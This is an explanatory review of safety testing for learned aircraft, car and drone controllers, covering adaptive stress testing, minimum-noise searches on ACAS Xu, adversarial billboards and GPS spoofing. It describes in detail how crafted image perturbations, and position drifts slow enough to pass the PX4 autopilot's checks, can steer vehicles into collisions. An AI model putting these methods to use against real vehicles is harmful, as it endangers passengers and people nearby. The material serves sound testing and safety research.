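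Even a permanent error of 2 m therefore moves this aircraft by only 2 m. To push it 10 m off the line, the error must be very large, grow as the view changes, or change direction at the right moments. The last two depend on the aircraft's movement, so a test on stored images cannot reveal them.

The chance of a long gap in detection also depends on whether misses cluster. Suppose a detector that processes eight images per second misses an approaching aircraft in one image out of five. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the aircraft in every image over a given second is 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 400,000. If the misses share a cause, such as glare, one miss is much more likely to be followed by another, and the chance of a long gap can't be calculated from the error rate per image alone.

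### Searching for a sequence of disturbances

Testing every sequence of disturbances is infeasible, because even with two possible disturbances per picture, 40 pictures allow about a trillion sequences. Adaptive stress testing narrows the search with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to make choices that earn a high total reward. Engineers normally use reinforcement learning to train a controller, but here the controller is already finished, and the program learns to choose disturbances that make the controller fail.

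The program needs very little from the simulator. The taxi experiment of Julian and colleagues used four functions:

- Initialize loads a chosen state.
- Step applies one disturbance and advances the simulation by one time step.
- IsTerminal checks whether the run has ended.
- IsFailure checks whether the current state counts as a failure.

After each step the program receives a reward R, which depends on the state s and the disturbance a:

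R = 0, if s is a failure

R = log p(a), if the run continues

R = −α − β · Dist(s), if the run has ended without a failure

Here p(a) is the likelihood of the disturbance and Dist(s) measures how far the run was from a failure. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying likelihoods, so the total reward of a failing run is the log-likelihood of its whole sequence of disturbances. The constants α and β are very large, so any failing run scores better than any harmless one. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) sets α to 10,000 in a textbook example with a pole balanced on a cart. The distance term helps the search before any run has failed, because it ranks a run that ended 1 m from the taxiway edge above one that ended 8 m away.

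The method comes from *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015), which describes tests of a prototype of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The US Federal Aviation Administration had supplied the prototype as a compiled program with hidden internal state, so the search could not save a promising moment in an encounter and return to it. Lee and colleagues instead let the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. A given sequence of seeds always produces the same encounter, so the search could return to any moment by replaying the seeds from the beginning. They report that the search did significantly better than plain random simulation at finding near mid-air collisions and at finding likely ones.

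*Adaptive Stress Testing*, a fuller account by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), gives figures for a later prototype. They searched 100 two-aircraft encounters with 2,000 simulated runs each and found a near mid-air collision in 18. For the other 82, they could not tell whether no collision was possible or the search had missed it. The simulated sensors were free of noise, and the search varied only how the pilots flew. In several failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to respond to their first advisory. An instruction to climb, which was right when the system issued it, then sent the aircraft that was now lower up towards the other.

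Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side on the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with the older system it was meant to replace. They rewarded seeds that led to a collision only with ACAS X. A tester could compare a retrained taxi network with its old version in the same way, to look for failures that the old version did not have.

### Tree search and deep Q-learning

The 2015 tests used Monte Carlo tree search, which had become known through computer Go. The program builds a tree with the start state at its root and one branch for each disturbance tried. From a state s that is already in the tree, it picks the disturbance a with the highest value of

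Q(s, a) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average total reward of the runs that took this branch, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s, a) is the number of times the program chose this disturbance in that state. The second term is a bonus for branches the program has seldom tried, and c sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose c = 100, the value Lee and colleagues used, and a state has been visited 100 times. Disturbance A has been tried 80 times with an average reward of −150, and disturbance B 20 times with an average of −170. The bonuses are 24 and 48, which bring A to −126 and B to −122. The program therefore tries B next, although A has the better average. As B is tried more often, its bonus shrinks and the choice depends more on its average reward.

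When the program reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, it adds the state and finishes the run with disturbances chosen by a simple default rule, such as picking at random. It then updates the averages along the path back to the root.

Deep Q-learning replaces these separate averages with a neural network that estimates Q for any state, so what the program learns in one state carries over to similar ones. In the taxi experiment, this produced a rule for choosing disturbances from any start position, whereas the tree covered only one start position near the centreline. Julian and colleagues needed 24 to 36 hours of computing time for deep Q-learning, compared with one to six hours for tree search.

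### The taxi experiment

Julian and colleagues used the flight simulator X-Plane 11 for the taxi tests described earlier. A program cropped the sky and the aircraft's nose out of each camera picture, converted the rest to a greyscale image of 128 by 256 pixels, divided it into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and averaged the 16 brightest pixels in each square. It then shifted the resulting 8 by 16 grid of values so that their mean was 0.5. The network that read these values had only 32 units in its hidden layers.

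A search over 128 pixel values for every picture would still have been far too large. Julian and colleagues therefore let the reinforcement learning program choose only a strength δ and a direction, and used Marabou, a tool that proves or refutes statements about a network's outputs, to find the pattern. For a given picture, Marabou either finds a disturbance within δ that raises the rudder command by at least ε or proves that none exists.

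To find the strongest disturbance, the program runs this check for ten values of ε at once, then narrows the search to the range between the largest value that gives a yes and the smallest that gives a no. If ε is known to lie between 0 and 0.3, the first round narrows the range to about 0.027 and the second to 0.0025. This is below the experiment's tolerance of 0.003, which corresponds to an offset error of 0.2 m. Halving the range each time would take seven rounds to get below that tolerance.

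A run counted as a failure if the aircraft went more than 10 m from the centreline before it reached 200 m along the taxiway, where the run ended. With two actions, the program could only push the rudder command up or down at full strength. With three, it could also leave the command undisturbed, and with more than three, it could choose weaker disturbances.

| Search | Actions | Maximum δ | Pictures until failure | Mean δ | Log-likelihood |
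|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 2 | 0.020 | no failure | – | – |
| Tree | 2 | 0.027 | no failure | – | – |
| Tree | 2 | 0.028 | 26 | 0.028 | −125.8 |
| Tree | 2 | 0.029 | 24 | 0.029 | −123.0 |
| Tree | 2 | 0.035 | 21 | 0.035 | −147.9 |
| Tree | 2 | 0.040 | 11 | 0.040 | −98.1 |
| Tree | 3 | 0.035 | 35 | 0.030 | −215.9 |
| Tree | 4 | 0.035 | 35 | 0.031 | −213.9 |
| Tree | 6 | 0.035 | 46 | 0.028 | −249.5 |
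| Deep Q | 2 | 0.035 | 28 | 0.035 | −197.2 |
| Deep Q | 4 | 0.035 | 39 | 0.033 | −252.9 |
| Deep Q | 6 | 0.035 | 27 | 0.032 | −166.7 |

Failures begin between δ = 0.027 and δ = 0.028, about seven brightness steps out of 255. Marabou's answer for each single picture is a proof, but the tree search covers only a small part of the possible sequences, from one start position, so 0.027 should not be called a safe limit.

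With random disturbances at δ = 0.035, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 m. This was a fair comparison in computing time, since drawing and testing 5,000 random disturbances took about as long as running Marabou.

At δ = 0.040, pushing the rudder command up on every picture was enough to take the aircraft off the left side of the taxiway. At 0.035, a constant push was too weak, for much the same reason that the constant 2 m error in the opening example moved the aircraft by only 2 m. The search found a sequence that first pushed the command down, so that the aircraft turned right, and then up, so that it swung back across the centreline and off the left side. An aircraft that crosses the line at an angle of 20° is already moving sideways at 1.7 m/s, so the same disturbance takes it further than it would from a straight start. With six actions, the aircraft swung from side to side several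 times before it left the taxiway.

Looking for the worst disturbance to each image separately would miss this failure, because the early pushes to the right reduce the error on the side where the aircraft finally leaves.

Julian and colleagues then looked for the cause. In pictures reconstructed from the disturbed inputs, the lines along the taxiway edges were so dark that they were hard to make out. The disturbances also changed the rudder command much more in the 14th and 15th seconds, when the aircraft was crossing the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. To check whether the gap mattered, they replayed the learned disturbance rule from different start points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge when it crossed between dashes and stayed on the taxiway when it did not. This finding is more useful to designers than the failing sequence alone, because it points to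 a taxiway feature they can vary in further tests and add to the training data.

### What does "most likely" mean?

For the likelihood of a disturbance, Julian and colleagues used a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so that small disturbances are more likely than large ones. The logarithm of its density is

ln p(δ) = −½ (δ/σ)² − ln σ − 0.919

where 0.919 is half the logarithm of 2π. They do not give σ, but the scores of all five two-action failures fit σ = 0.01 if the term −ln σ is left out:

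score per picture = −½ (δ/0.01)² − 0.919

At δ = 0.028, the score per picture is −3.92 − 0.919 = −4.839, so 26 pictures total −125.8. At δ = 0.040, it is −8 − 0.919 = −8.919, so 11 pictures total −98.1. The shorter sequence ranks as more likely even though each of its disturbances is stronger. Each extra picture lowers the total by at least 0.919, even with no disturbance. Without that constant, the totals would be −101.9 and −88.0, and the shorter sequence would still rank as more likely, but by a smaller margin.

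Including −ln σ adds 4.605 per picture, which brings the 26-picture sequence to about −6.1 and the 11-picture sequence to about −47.5, reversing their order. This can happen because the scores are based on probability densities, not probabilities. To get a probability, each disturbance's density must be multiplied by the width of a chosen window around its listed value. The published scores correspond to a window of 0.01. The reversed order corresponds to a window of 1, the entire range from black to white, which makes no sense for disturbances of 0.03. The two sequences would tie at a window of about 0.063, which is still larger than either disturbance, so the published order is more reasonable. Log-likelihoods can only be compared between sequences of different lengths if the window is stated.

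A more serious problem is that the distribution describes only δ, the largest change to any pixel, and ignores the pattern. A uniform haze and Marabou's worst pattern get the same likelihood if their largest pixel changes are equal. If 128 pixels varied independently, the chance that all of them moved in the harmful direction on a single picture would be 1 in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹. The score also treats successive pictures as independent, whereas a dirty lens or a wet taxiway stays the same from one picture to the next. The model therefore greatly overstates the chance that random noise would produce the computed patterns, and it may understate the chance of a lasting disturbance.

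More realistic models have similar difficulties. Lee and colleagues used a statistical model of pilot behaviour fitted to radar data from the US national airspace. One near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's response time, had a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. They call this density an unnormalised measure of likelihood, so it is not the chance of an accident. In another near collision, one aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended fast. Its density was twelve times as high, yet Lee and colleagues judged that combination of manoeuvres very unlikely in operation.

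Koren and colleagues argue that the most likely failure is useful partly because no other failure is more likely. This limits the probability of each individual failure, but not the probability of failure overall. A million failing sequences, each with a probability of one in a billion, would add up to a probability of one in a thousand, so estimating the total requires other methods.

The argument also assumes that the search found the most likely failure, but Koren and colleagues warn that it can settle on a local optimum. In the taxi results, for example, the tree search with two actions found a 21-picture sequence that scored −147.9. The same full-strength disturbances of ±0.035 were available with three, four and six actions, so the search could have chosen that sequence again, but it returned sequences that scored between −213.9 and −249.5. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the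 many weak disturbances that the search has to consider when there are more actions. To save time, they also estimated the random endings of many runs by interpolating between stored ones, which may have made the search less accurate.

A designer may find the smallest δ that leads to failure easier to use than the likelihood score. If the designer can show that the camera and lighting keep every pixel's error within 0.03, that rules out the 11-picture sequence but not the 26-picture one, whatever their scores.

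### When the vehicle leaves the recorded path

The taxi experiment allowed a new pattern for every image, but a pattern on a physical object stays the same while the vehicle moves past it. The tester could record a drive, compute one universal perturbation for all the recorded images, and place it in the scene. However, *DeepManeuver* (von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum, 2023) points out that the better the pattern works, the further the vehicle moves from the recorded path, and the less the new images resemble those used to compute it. The pattern's effect then fades and the vehicle recovers. The steering also limits how fast the wheels can turn, so a large error on one image may change the vehicle's direction only slightly before the next image arrives.

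They tested this on a simulated road car, with the pattern on a roadside billboard. The car's camera took 15 images per second, and a network turned each image into a steering command. They name drones as a possible use but did not test any.

DeepManeuver runs the simulator and the optimisation in alternation. The car advances one step, the program records the new image xₙ, and it updates the billboard pattern r by minimising

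L₁(f(xₙ + r), target) + Σₜ L₂(f(xₜ + r), ψₜ)

where f is the steering network, L₁ and L₂ are error measures, and the sum runs over all earlier images. The first term moves the steering command for the current image towards the target, for example a full left turn. The sum keeps the commands for earlier images close to the steering angles ψₜ that the car actually took. Without it, an update that works well on the current image could change the earlier part of the drive, and the car would never arrive at the position where the update is needed.

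Von Stein and colleagues compared three methods of designing billboards meant to force a car to turn left or right. They tested each turn on a straight road, a left-hand curve and a right-hand curve, which gave six scenarios. The first method was their reimplementation of DeepBillboard, which computes a pattern from recorded images. The second was an improved version that added random noise during the optimisation and used a second recorded drive, but still worked only from recordings. The third, DeepManeuver, also brought the simulator into the optimisation. For each combination of method, scenario and billboard resolution, they made 50 billboards and drove past each one ten times. Averaged over all conditions, the car crashed or left the road in 26.1% of runs with DeepBillboard, 38.3% with the improved version and 46.9% with DeepManeuver. The noise and the extra recording therefore added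 about 12 percentage points, and the simulator added fewer than nine.

The benefit of the closed loop varied greatly with the manoeuvre. On the straight road, with a billboard of 10 by 10 coloured squares, all three methods forced the car off to the right in more than 99% of runs. DeepBillboard never forced it off to the left, while the improved version did so in 5.8% of runs and DeepManeuver in 30.4%. Von Stein and colleagues attribute this difference between right and left to the training data, which contained more right turns than left turns. DeepManeuver did worse than DeepBillboard for a left turn on a right-hand curve with the finest billboard, succeeding in 3.4% of runs against 17.6%. It also tended to do worse as the resolution rose, which the researchers take as a sign that the pattern had fitted the particular drive too closely.

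DeepManeuver also takes longer, because it repeats the optimisation at every step. With a starting point 28 m from the billboard, it took 405 seconds to make a pattern, compared with 53 seconds for DeepBillboard.

A road with a billboard differs greatly from a taxiway or an approach path, and the billboard's pattern is a patch rather than faint noise. But recorded images fall short for the same reason with any vehicle that steers by its camera. An aircraft that drifts off the centreline sees the taxiway from positions missing from the recording, and a pattern that did no harm in a replay could still be improved until it causes harm.

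### Which prediction errors lead off the runway?

Adaptive stress testing finds individual failing runs, while reachability analysis looks for all the states from which the aircraft will leave the runway, a set called the backward reachable tube. Chakraborty and colleagues computed this set for TaxiNet in X-Plane. They varied the aircraft's position and heading, the time of day and the cloud cover, but did not perturb the images, so the errors they found were the network's own.

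The calculation gives each state a value V, the smallest margin to the runway edge that the aircraft will have in the next ten seconds. If the margin is 4 m now, 2 m a moment later and −0.5 m after that, V is −0.5 m and the state belongs to the tube. The calculation can work backwards, because V for the current state is the smaller of the current margin and the V of the state that follows.

The program therefore needs only the steering command at each state, not a full simulated run from every start. Chakraborty and colleagues rendered one image at each of about a million states, recorded the steering command, and trained a second neural network to estimate V. This took about 15 hours. They estimate that simulating a million six-second runs would have taken about 70 days. Because the second network only approximates V, the resulting tube shows where failures are probable but does not prove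 that states outside it are safe.

Some failures had little to do with the network, because an aircraft that starts close to the runway's edge and points towards it cannot turn in time, however good the network's estimates are. Others came from the runway markings. In one morning run, TaxiNet mistook a stripe at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft along it off the runway. From the same position at night, the stripe was too dark to detect and the aircraft taxied correctly. Further along the same runway, the aircraft stayed on course in the morning but left the runway at night, when the network could no longer detect the centreline. Cloud made little difference. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to the averaging step that shrinks the images before the network processes them.

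They then compared the tube with the prediction errors and found that large errors did not reliably mark the dangerous states. In some states the network's error was above the chosen threshold, but the aircraft stayed on the runway, probably because the controller corrected the course on later images. In others the error was below the threshold, and the aircraft left the runway. Raising or lowering the threshold did not remove the mismatch, and neither did using a common substitute for the prediction error, the disagreement between several networks trained for the same task. Five versions of TaxiNet agreed on wrong estimates in some of the failing states and disagreed in harmless ones near the middle of the runway.

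If testers rank images from the open-loop results on runway and aircraft detectors by the size of the error, or by the perturbation needed to cause it, they can put harmless cases at the top and leave out the start of a real failure. The reachable tube can also miss the start of a failure, because it covers only ten seconds. A drift that takes 26 seconds to reach the edge, like the weakest failing sequence in the taxi experiment, would enter the tube only in its last ten seconds, so its start would look safe.

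The two methods could complement each other. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise images that lead to failure, and most of its mistakes lay near the boundary of the tube, where almost identical images can come from a run that stays on the runway and one that leaves it. Small perturbations can most easily cause a failure there, so a stress test that starts from states just outside the boundary might find failures at a lower δ than one that starts on the centreline.

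## How can small input errors make the decision module choose a collision?

Many collision-avoidance modules pick one manoeuvre from a short list, so a slightly wrong input can replace a left turn with a right turn. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that a wrong advisory could steer the aircraft towards the intruder. The taxi controller, by contrast, computes its rudder command with a smooth formula, so a slightly wrong estimate changes the command only slightly.

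### How an advisory flips

The compressed version of ACAS Xu has 45 neural networks. According to *DeepSafe*, the designers fixed two of the seven inputs, the time until loss of vertical separation and the previous advisory, at set values, so each network takes only the other five. Each network has one output per advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest output (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

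Suppose a left turn costs 0.40 and a right turn 0.42. The system turns left, with a margin m of 0.02, and an input error that closes this margin flips the choice. If the costs are nearly linear around this state, the smallest such error is

ε ≈ m / Σᵢ |gᵢ|

Here gᵢ measures how strongly input i changes the gap between the two costs, and ε is a fraction of each input's range. If the sensitivities were 1.0 for distance, 2.5 for bearing and 1.5 for the intruder's heading, ε would be 0.02/5, or 0.4%. With a distance range of 60,760 ft and a full circle for each angle, that is an error of 243 ft in distance and 1.4° in each angle. An error in the bearing alone would have to reach 2.9° to have the same effect.

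Any rule with only a few possible outputs has such boundaries. The original ACAS Xu table has them, and keeps them even when compressed without a neural network, as in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026). A single flip at a boundary is often harmless, because the two turns score about the same there and either may avoid the intruder. That may be why the specialists consulted for *DeepSafe* dismissed its adversarial examples as border cases. Repeated flips are more dangerous, because an aircraft that turns left, then right, then left again stays close to its original course.

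### Why the moment of the flip matters

In a simplified example, an aircraft flying at 800 ft/s on a collision course has to move at least 500 ft sideways. It turns at 3° per second, with no delay before the turn starts. With 20 seconds left, a correct turn moves it about 7,600 ft sideways. If it turns the wrong way for the first second, it still moves about 6,300 ft. With five seconds left, a correct turn moves it 520 ft, just enough, but turning the wrong way for the first second cuts this to about 150 ft.

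A flip can also affect later advisories after the input error is gone. The previous advisory determines which of the 45 networks the system uses next, so after a wrong left turn, a different network chooses the following advisory.

*Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) measures how timing affects a learned controller that steers one aircraft through crossing traffic. One network scores nine combinations of speed and heading changes for safety, another scores them for progress towards the destination, and the controller combines the scores. In 500 undisturbed simulated flights with ten air routes, the collision rate was 2.0%.

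They then perturbed the controller's inputs with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.03. The program used the controller's own scores to choose 25% of the time steps, and perturbing only those raised the collision rate as much as perturbing every step. In one safe state, with no other aircraft nearby, the safety network gave all nine actions about the same score, so a wrong choice would have mattered little. Close to another aircraft, the scores differed much more.

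Wang and colleagues compared four controllers, and only the one with the lowest undisturbed collision rate reacted strongly to the timed perturbations. They attribute this to its accurate scores, which an attacker could use to pick the best moments to perturb the input. A controller may therefore withstand a timed attack only because its scores are a poor guide to timing. A tester can check this by also perturbing every step. The simulation was a two-dimensional proof of concept in which the other aircraft kept a fixed speed and heading.

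### A search for the least noise

An attack at a fixed budget can show that a collision is possible, but not whether a smaller budget would have been enough. Krish and colleagues (2023), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, developed a search that finds the smallest sufficient noise for controllers with a limited set of actions. They describe each step of a flight by

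xᵢ₊₁ = h(xᵢ, a(xᵢ + δᵢ))

where xᵢ is the true state, δᵢ the noise, a the action that the network chooses from the noisy state, and h the simulator. The noise affects the choice of action, but the aircraft moves from its true position. The noise level of a whole flight is its largest single error, with each variable measured as a share of its range:

Δ = maxᵢ ‖δᵢ‖∞

The program builds a tree whose nodes are states and whose branches are actions. Adaptive stress testing can also use a tree, but it samples branches to find likely failures, whereas this program searches them in order of how much noise they involve.

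For each branch, the program finds the smallest noise that makes the network choose that action. It uses nnenum, a verification tool that does the same job as Marabou in the taxi experiment. Starting from the full range, it repeatedly halves the search interval until the noise limit is accurate to 0.01% of the range, which takes 14 halvings. For ACAS Xu, one of the five advisories needs no noise, so a single state can require up to 4 × 14 = 56 calls to nnenum.

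A small example shows how the search proceeds. An aircraft makes up to three decisions, each time either turning or flying straight. It escapes once it has turned twice and collides once it has flown straight twice. Without noise, the network always turns. The noise needed to make it fly straight depends on what it has done so far:

| Decisions so far | Noise needed to fly straight |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
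| Turn | 0.3% |
| Turn, straight | 0.7% |
| Straight | 0.4% |
| Straight, turn | 0.6% |

The search first follows the path that needs no noise, which is two turns and an escape. The open path that needs the least noise is then "turn, straight" at 0.3%. From there, another turn leads to an escape, while flying straight leads to a collision at 0.7%. The search continues because "straight" as a first decision is still open at 0.5%. Flying straight again from there needs 0.4%, which is less than the 0.5% already used, so "straight, straight" ends in a collision at a noise level of 0.5%. This is the lowest noise level that causes a collision, since the only remaining collision path, "straight, turn, straight", needs 0.6%. A program that always took the next flip needing the least noise would have started with the one at 0.3% and ended with a collision at 0.7%.

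The proof follows from this order. Suppose the search returned a collision at 0.5% although another path led to a collision at 0.45%. Every step of that other path would need at most 0.45%. Since the program always continues the open path that needs the least noise, it would have followed this one to its end before accepting the collision at 0.5%, so no such path can exist. An interrupted search is useful for the same reason, because if the program has reached 0.4% without finding a collision, no collision from that state is possible with less noise.

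The search can run forward from a start state or backward from a collision. A forward search needs a maximum flight length, because a good controller may fly safely forever when there is no noise. A backward search traces which states and actions could have led to the collision, and stops when it reaches a safe state. This requires a simulator that can reverse time. For ACAS Xu, Krish and colleagues searched backward, because there are far fewer collision states than possible start states. They counted a start state as safe if the system would issue "clear of conflict" twice in a row.

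### What the search proves

The guarantee applies to one start state, or to one collision state in a backward search. It depends on the simulator's accuracy and, in a forward search, on the maximum length. In the ACAS Xu tests, the noise affected distance and angles but not speeds, which stayed constant. A speed error could therefore cause a collision that the guarantee does not cover.

To find the most vulnerable state, Krish and colleagues repeated the search from many states, which they chose using Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a smooth statistical model to the noise levels found so far and uses it to pick a next state that may need less noise. For ACAS Xu, it came close to the lowest known level after about 110 searches, while random choice needed more than 200. But it settled on a state at 0.65%, although a regular grid of states included one at 0.63%. The model assumes smooth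 changes, but the noise level changed abruptly around that state. The grid could also have missed a state between its points that needs even less noise, so 0.63% is the lowest level among the tested states, not a proven minimum for all encounters.

Bak and Tran found near mid-air collisions in the compressed ACAS Xu system without any sensor noise, so the least noise that leads to a collision is zero for the system as a whole. In one case, the aircraft flew at 964.1 ft/s and had 75 seconds until the loss of vertical separation. Bak and Tran suspect that a sudden jump in the network's input between two steps caused the collision. They proved that a version with rounded inputs is safe at speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. Krish and colleagues excluded start states from which the aircraft would have collided without noise, so their figures measure how easily noise turns a safe encounter into an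 unsafe one.

### Results for ACAS Xu and formation flight

In the most vulnerable ACAS Xu encounter, noise of 0.63% was enough to cause a near mid-air collision. This corresponds to errors of up to 385 ft in distance and about 2.3° in each angle. The system was most sensitive to errors in the bearing to the intruder. A bearing error of 4.96° alone was enough to cause a collision, while noise in the other inputs had to be much larger if the bearing was accurate. None of the sampled collisions that needed less than 1% noise started with one aircraft chasing the other.

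In the rejoin task, a wingman must stay in formation with a lead aircraft without coming within 150 ft of it. The network chooses from 16 combinations of rudder and throttle. Across 16 starting positions, the lowest noise that led to a violation was 7.2% of the range, or about 72 ft in the measured positions.

Krish and colleagues summarise the noise in their results as under 1% of each variable's range. This is true for ACAS Xu and a simulated lunar lander (0.1%), but not for the rejoin task or balancing a pole on a cart (1.6%). Percentages are also a poor guide to which aircraft is more sensitive. The 72 ft error in the rejoin task is less than a fifth of the 385 ft error in the ACAS Xu encounter, but it is a larger percentage because the range is only 1,000 ft. Designers should compare the errors in feet and degrees with the accuracy of their sensors.

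In both aircraft tasks, most collision paths had noise in more than 75% of their steps, and none had it in only one step. A single large error could still cause a collision, but the search minimises the largest error, so it spreads the noise over many small errors whenever it can. When Wang and colleagues fixed the size of the error instead, noise in a quarter of the steps was enough. A tester who expects rare but large sensor faults should limit the number of noisy steps and search for the smallest error under that limit.

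In the ACAS Xu encounters, the largest input errors tended to come near the end, when the correct advisory is clearer and harder to change. Changing the advisory earlier takes a smaller error but leaves time to recover. In the rejoin task, the largest error often came at the start.

Krish and colleagues also replayed the noisy rejoin observations on a version of the controller with continuous commands. The wingman came close to the 150 ft limit but never crossed it. A minimum-noise path is specific to the network it was computed for, so the tester has to repeat the search after any change to the controller.

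They compared their search with three earlier attacks, but only on the pole-balancing task, using 50 trials in which 1.6% noise was the proven minimum for a successful attack. The first attack perturbs the input whenever the controller strongly prefers one action, and it needed at least 14.7% noise to succeed in any trial. The second plans the most damaging run of consecutive steps and needed at least 13.2%. Both perturbed about eight steps. The third trains a network to choose the noise. It first succeeded at 1.65% and needed 2.5% to succeed in every trial. It perturbed all 15 steps, while some minimum-noise paths had only six noisy steps.

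The trained attack came close to the minimum noise without a verification tool, so it could be useful for networks too large for such tools. However, it can't prove that less noise would be harmless. The tree search is limited to small problems. With 16 possible actions per decision, 15 decisions allow about 10¹⁸ paths, so the search is practical only if it can skip nearly all of them.

### Position errors in drone traffic

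Learned policies for drones face similar errors. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) tests a policy that keeps delivery drones apart on crossing routes. Each second, a drone speeds up or slows down by 2.57 m/s, or keeps its speed. The policy uses the drone's own GPS position and those broadcast by up to five others, so GPS errors can affect every position it receives.

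In the test, the policy received a perturbed observation with probability R at each step. Errors could reach 60 m along each horizontal axis, 2 m/s in speed and 5° in heading. The position limit comes from measurements between tall buildings, where reflected signals cause errors of 10 to 60 m. A one-step formula gives the perturbed observation:

S′ = S − κ · sign(∇V(S))

S is the true traffic state, κ contains the error limits, and V is a network's estimate of how well the flight will go. This is the fast gradient sign method with a different limit for each variable.

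Across 100 simulated episodes, near mid-air collisions (drones less than 100 m apart) stayed close to zero until R reached about 0.25. They then rose steeply to about 18 per episode at R = 0.95, compared with about five for a policy retrained on such errors. The flat start is plausible because a wrong speed command moves the drone only about 2.6 m if the policy reverses it a second later. As R grows, more wrong commands occur in a row and their effects add up.

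These perturbations are not small compared with the required separation. If two drones have position errors of 60 m in opposite directions, the distance between them can be wrong by 120 m, more than the 100 m limit. The formula lowers V, so it tends to make traffic look more dangerous than it is, and the drones respond to conflicts that may not exist. Errors that make a real conflict look harmless are also important, but the test leaves them out because they would usually raise V.

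*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) covers this opposite case for obstacles, using false positions that make them seem further away. It measures the gap between perceived and true clearance, because a drone can complete its mission and still pass dangerously close to an obstacle. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) counts conflicts, which also avoids relying on mission success.

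### Errors that pass the autopilot's checks

Zongo and colleagues decide separately at each step whether to perturb the observation, and they note that this does not cover a position error that grows slowly in one direction. Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025) studied such a drift in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*. Their policy receives a depth image and the distance and direction to the destination, and outputs a speed and a turn ten times a second. A false position changes the distance and direction but leaves the depth image correct. Jung and colleagues argue that, because one network combines all these inputs, the distance and direction can outweigh an obstacle visible in the depth image.

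The attack was tested under two sets of assumptions. In the first, the attacker knows the policy and the drone's true position, can estimate the depth image, and can supply any false position because nothing checks it. In the second, the attacker needs to know only the true position, but the false position has to pass the PX4 autopilot's checks.

PX4 combines its sensor data in an extended Kalman filter. The filter predicts the drone's next position from its motion and compares the prediction with the GPS measurement. If the difference is too large, the filter rejects the measurement, and repeated rejections indicate a fault or an attack. In the simulations, this check limited how fast the position error could grow to about 1 m per second. It does not limit the total error, so a drift at this rate reaches 20 m after 20 seconds.

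With the drift limited in this way, the drone flew into an obstacle 100 m ahead in both layouts that Jung and colleagues show. The destination was directly behind the obstacle in one layout and 30 m to the side in the other. Without false positions, the drone avoided the obstacle. They report no collision rates or numbers of trials, so the flights show that such a collision is possible in simulation but not how often it would happen. They also simulated the policy and the autopilot separately, and applied the limit measured on the autopilot to the policy's inputs. In a combined system, the drone's manoeuvres could change how the filter responds.

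For a tester who adds such errors in a simulator, a realistic budget for the position error eₜ has two limits:

‖eₜ‖ ≤ κ and ‖eₜ − eₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ρ · Δt

Zongo and colleagues limit the error's size κ but not its rate of change ρ, so the error can jump by 60 m in a second, which a filter like PX4's would probably reject. Jung and colleagues limit the rate but give no maximum size. If the error were limited to 60 m and could change by at most 1 m per second, it would take a minute to reach its maximum, and the search would have to plan well ahead.

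### Errors in depth images

Jung and colleagues consider attacks on depth images impractical because they require precise changes to many pixels. Testers do not face this difficulty, but recent experiments with learned planners still mostly use natural or random depth errors. Few published studies appear to report collision rates for computed errors.

*Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) separates planning errors from sensor errors. The planner learned from perfect simulated depth images and then received real ones from a depth camera. The researchers checked its paths against the obstacles in the camera's image and against the obstacles' true positions. The collision rate was much lower for the obstacles in the image, and the planner mostly avoided them. Many of the remaining collisions involved obstacles that were missing from the image or in the wrong place in it.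 This suggests that a search for failures should use perturbations that remove or shift obstacles, since changing the image's general look had little effect.

In *Cross-Modal Reinforcement Learning for Navigation with Degraded Depth Measurements* (2026), the training program covers half of some depth images with patches but leaves the greyscale image intact. A policy that performs well under random patches could still fail when a search chooses where to put the patch, because the search could hide the obstacle straight ahead at the worst moment.

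### Good perception scores and failed plans

In a complete system, many of the decision module's input errors come from perception, which engineers often judge by an average score. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, looked for errors that score well and still make the planner fail. Their evidence comes from simulated cars, not aircraft. They state the problem as

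maximise m(ŷ, y) subject to r(τ) < 0

where y is the true scene, ŷ the perceived scene, m the perception score, and r a safety margin that becomes negative when the drive τ ends in a collision.

The search needs no access to the planner's code. It first hides each other vehicle for a whole drive to find which ones matter, then shortens the gap in detection as far as it can while the car still collides. In a second stage, it makes random changes, such as restoring some detections and shifting others slightly. It keeps a change if the score rises and the collision remains.

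The results below use the nuScenes detection score, which combines missed and false detections with errors in the bounding boxes. A perfect score is 1.

| Manoeuvre | Missed detections | Correct detections | Mean position error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car in lane | 148 | 327 | 0.06 m | 0.81 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 67 | 615 | 0.00 m | 0.94 |
| Overtaking | 22 | 706 | 0.10 m | 0.96 |
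| Right turn | 27 | 600 | 0.02 m | 0.97 |
| Left turn | 1 | 389 | 0.06 m | 0.98 |

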